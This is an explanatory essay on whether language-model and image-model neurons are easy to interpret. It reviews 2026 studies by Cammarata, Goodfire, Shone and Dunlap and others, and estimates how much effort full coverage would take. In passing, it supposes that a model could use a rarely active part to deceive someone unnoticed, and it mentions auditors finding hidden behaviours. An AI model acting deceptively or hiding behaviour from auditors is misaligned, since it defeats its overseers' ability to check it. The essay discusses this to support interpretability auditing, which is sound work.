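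The researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure overstates coverage, because a successful graph showed only some of the mechanisms involved. The graphs took each head's attention pattern as given, so they could show that a head had copied "leys" from an earlier "Dursleys", but not why it had attended to that earlier token, which is the more interesting half of what an induction head does. Error terms stood in for whatever the features failed to capture. Each graph also described a single prompt, and interference weights made it hard to combine the graphs into a general account of the model.

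Researchers may not need the substitute layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own MLP neurons describe its computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they built a method for tracing circuits through those neurons. Others had already argued that neurons could be meaningful units, but Arora and colleagues were the first to show this level of sparsity.

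### A second look at the car and the dogs

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore benefits if people believe that neural networks are easy to interpret, which makes tests by outsiders more valuable.

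In October 2026 Cammarata published a long essay that he called informal and a working hypothesis. He begins by rejecting the best-known evidence for superposition. *Zoom In* had described a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread, in the next layer, across several neurons that detected dogs. Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in dog neurons to save space, and that later neurons recovered it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He adds that it was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example.

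According to 高 (2026), a Chinese trade-press account titled *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the neurons seem to respond instead to symmetrical objects that face the camera, whether dogs or cars. The mistake came from feature visualisation, in which a computer alters an image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs contain far more dogs than cars, so the altered images drifted toward dogs.

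Cammarata's team adjusted the method to stay closer to how real images activate a neuron, and also looked at what suppresses each neuron most. They found that the famous neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars responded to V shapes, including a fox's face and the spray from a fireboat, and that round shapes suppressed it. This account is better than a list of unrelated objects because it predicts responses to things not on the list.

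Neurons could still be hard to interpret even if these examples of superposition were disproved. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways for a neuron to become polysemantic. One is the earlier example of size and colour, where two neurons each respond to a mixture of the two features. Neither neuron has a simple meaning, although there are as many neurons as features and therefore no superposition.

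Cammarata's retrained version of InceptionV1 is more direct evidence. He kept the model's size and training data but added later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), layers that Cammarata restricted to very few neurons stayed interpretable, and sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

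Architecture matters here. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image model, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the main directions of variation in the activations. This result is compatible with Cammarata's view, but it means that researchers can't assume the neurons in any given network are easy to interpret.

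A small version of InceptionV1 has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for specific kinds. A bigger network therefore makes finer distinctions, which gives researchers more to explain, even if each neuron is easy to understand. The car neurons might form a family that one explanation mostly covers, but the fact that each is easy to understand doesn't show that they do.

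### Neurons that branch

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. Their neurons are usually gated, which means that each one multiplies two numbers it computes from the residual stream:

output = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x) × w

Here x is the residual stream, g and u are the neuron's incoming weights, and w is the fixed vector it adds to the stream. SiLU is a smoother version of ReLU. The product of the first two terms can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron can add either w or its opposite. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles.

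In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand about 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Counting poles instead of neurons raises the success rate, because a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two successes.

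Cammarata warns against taking the numbers too precisely. They depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before a researcher ignores it. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so a lower threshold makes its job look broader. When he looked more closely at only the strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were relatively small.

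He attributes most of the remaining untidiness to recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related patterns during training, and then patterns related to those. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

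Cammarata calls recursive generalization a motif, although it is a pattern in how neurons develop, not a pattern of connections. It could help an investigator who finds a puzzling neuron by suggesting a search for a missing link, but it doesn't identify the link. It could also explain too much, because people can connect almost any two ideas through a few reasonable steps. 高 describes a neuron that spread from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Snapshots from training are a fairer test, since the neuron should acquire the intermediate responses before the final one. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow and that the idea holds up everywhere he has looked. The idea would be more convincing if people who didn't know which pairs of concepts came from real neurons found fewer such chains between the random pairs.

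*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a model's neurons can be easy to describe one at a time even if nobody understands how they work together.

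### Testing the descriptions

The following month Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which addresses part of Potts's complaint. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like OLMoE, is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks.

The team first ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations for each token. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations matter this little, Cammarata's decision to focus on strong ones is easier to defend.

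They then traced what activates each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output. They grouped each neuron's uses into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The team acknowledges that some neurons really are polysemantic.

AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing an ablated neuron's activity with these predictions repaired 73% of the damage that such a test could repair. The descriptions also helped produce text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

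The simulation result is the most informative of these because the test requires a description to predict how strongly a neuron fires and checks whether the errors affect the model. Telling relevant passages from random text is much easier. The description "Colorado" might pass that test even if the neuron responded only to the state's ski resorts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes how many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and some causal tests, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Prediction tests also provide some protection against this problem, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that descriptions of features from a random network could sometimes score well too.

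### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it contributes "John" to the output, so it is less polysemantic than it first appears. An automated description based on when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

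In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is lower than Cammarata's share of poorly understood poles, but the two figures measure different things, because a neuron could add one concept at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole but never both at once. They also read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, a tool that finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, as an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread explains. The J-lens probably works best for neurons whose effect has an obvious name, such as "John".

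These results, like those of Arora and colleagues, came from outside Goodfire, so the case for studying neurons doesn't rest on one company's work. That case also doesn't require superposition to be absent everywhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors adds that a Goodfire method for dividing a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

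If Linsefors is right, part of the original obstacle remains. One neuron influences another through the residual stream, so interference weights could still obscure the connections between two perfectly clean neurons. Motifs could then be harder to find than the neurons in them.

### What the small rise in loss might hide

Even a 2.9% rise in loss can represent a large drop in ability. In 2020 OpenAI researchers estimated that loss is roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power of −0.05. By that rule, a model whose loss is 2.9% higher performs like one trained with about 56% of the compute. This is still a much smaller drop than Bushnaq (2024) reported in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, where inserting a sparse autoencoder into just one layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth of the compute.

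Bushnaq also warned that a method could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. If the average loss is 2 nats per token, 2.9% of it is 0.058 nats. If losing a skill adds 5 nats on one token in 10,000, the average rises by only 0.0005 nats, so the model could lose more than 100 such skills within the 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the sparsity holds across sizes. The study covered 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one had to keep active per token to stay within the same 2.9%.

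| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold. Explaining a single prediction of the largest model would mean considering over a quarter of a million active neurons, unless most of them could be treated in groups.

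inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure depends on what one counts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. Including it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%, or to 12% if one ranks all the neurons together and keeps the strongest. In two other mixtures of experts, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens among the experts. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this is true of Goodfire's model.

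The results also depend on which text is used to test the descriptions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability is most useful for behaviour that nobody expected, and suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary text could fail on all of these.

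### Describing every neuron and saving work

The new results mostly support the claim that an automated agent can describe each neuron, which is different from the claim that explaining one neuron saves work on others. If agents have to examine every neuron separately, Goodfire's method is a version of the automation that Christiano proposed, which doesn't depend on recurring motifs.

Some of the evidence does bear on whether recurring parts save researchers work. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. A researcher who has worked out what a direction means in one layer can therefore often use that knowledge in others. In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that finetuning, or further training for a particular purpose,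 reuses the functions that neurons acquired earlier. Descriptions of the original model should therefore remain useful for its finetuned versions. Comparing an original model with its finetuned version also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

Both reduce the number of terms needed to describe neurons. This makes it easier to recognise what a neuron contributes, but it doesn't show that the circuits connecting neurons follow a small number of patterns.

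### Common uses and rare parts

Even without shared patterns, a researcher could account for a lot of behaviour by explaining the most common parts first. How much depends on how unevenly the model uses its parts. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed an answer in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They conjectured that networks learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which they called quanta, and that how often these are useful follows a power law:

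frequency of the kth most common part ∝ 1 / k^(1 + α)

The conjecture would explain why models improve smoothly as they grow, even if they learn each piece suddenly. A larger model has room for more pieces, and each new one is useful a little less often than the last. Michaud and colleagues showed this in small networks trained on artificial tasks that occurred with the right frequencies. Their evidence from language models was more tentative, because it depended on sorting a model's predictions into groups that may not match its real parts.

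Suppose that a model has a million parts and, for simplicity, that α is 0, so the second most common part is used half as often as the first, the third one-third as often, and so on.

| Parts explained | Share of all parts | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 84% |

Explaining the thousand most common parts would cover more than half of all uses but leave 99.9% of the parts unexplained. The most common part would account for 7% of uses, and the 500,000th would appear about once in 7 million uses. If the model used such a rare part to deceive someone, a researcher who could explain most uses could easily have missed it.

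The share of predictions fully explained is much lower, because a prediction can need several parts. If each prediction uses ten parts, chosen independently, then a set of parts that covers 84% of uses would fully explain only 17% of predictions. Fully explaining half the predictions would take about 380,000 parts.

The example also shows why coverage gets harder to maintain as models grow. If the number of parts rose from one million to ten million, a researcher would need about 3,300 explanations instead of 1,000 to keep covering 52% of uses, and about 690,000 instead of 100,000 to keep covering 84%. The work needed for high coverage would therefore grow almost as fast as the model, while modest coverage would require a much smaller increase.

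Researchers could explain the rare parts with little extra effort if most of them were variants of common ones, as a neuron for one car model might be a variant of a neuron for another. The power law doesn't rule this out, because it describes how often a model uses its parts, not how similar they are.

### What researchers have measured

The earlier estimate of the effort needed to explain a network was *Kc* + *Nr*, and a second version allowed for a share *e* of exceptions. The 2026 studies are much more useful for estimating some of these quantities than others.

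| Quantity | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| *N*, the number of parts | Easy to count for neurons, with about 1.3 million in the largest Gemma 3 model, but unknown for circuits |
| *c*, the effort of explaining a part from scratch | Much lower for short descriptions, which agents can now write; Cammarata's team spent months on the curve family |
| *r*, the effort of checking an instance | Automated tests now exist for single neurons, but not for whether a circuit follows a known pattern |
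| *K*, the number of distinct patterns | Unmeasured in language models |
| *e*, the share of exceptions | Unmeasured in language models |

Cammarata's 2% to 4% of poorly understood poles should not be used as an estimate of *e*, because an exception is a part that departs from its family, and such a part may be easy to describe. If every neuron in a network had a clear and unique job, the network would score 100% in his audit, yet every neuron would need its own explanation.

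Researchers could estimate *K* with existing tools by grouping neurons or circuits into families, explaining one member of each, and predicting how the others behave before examining them. Repeating this in the small and large versions of Gemma 3 would show whether the number of families grows more slowly than the number of neurons.
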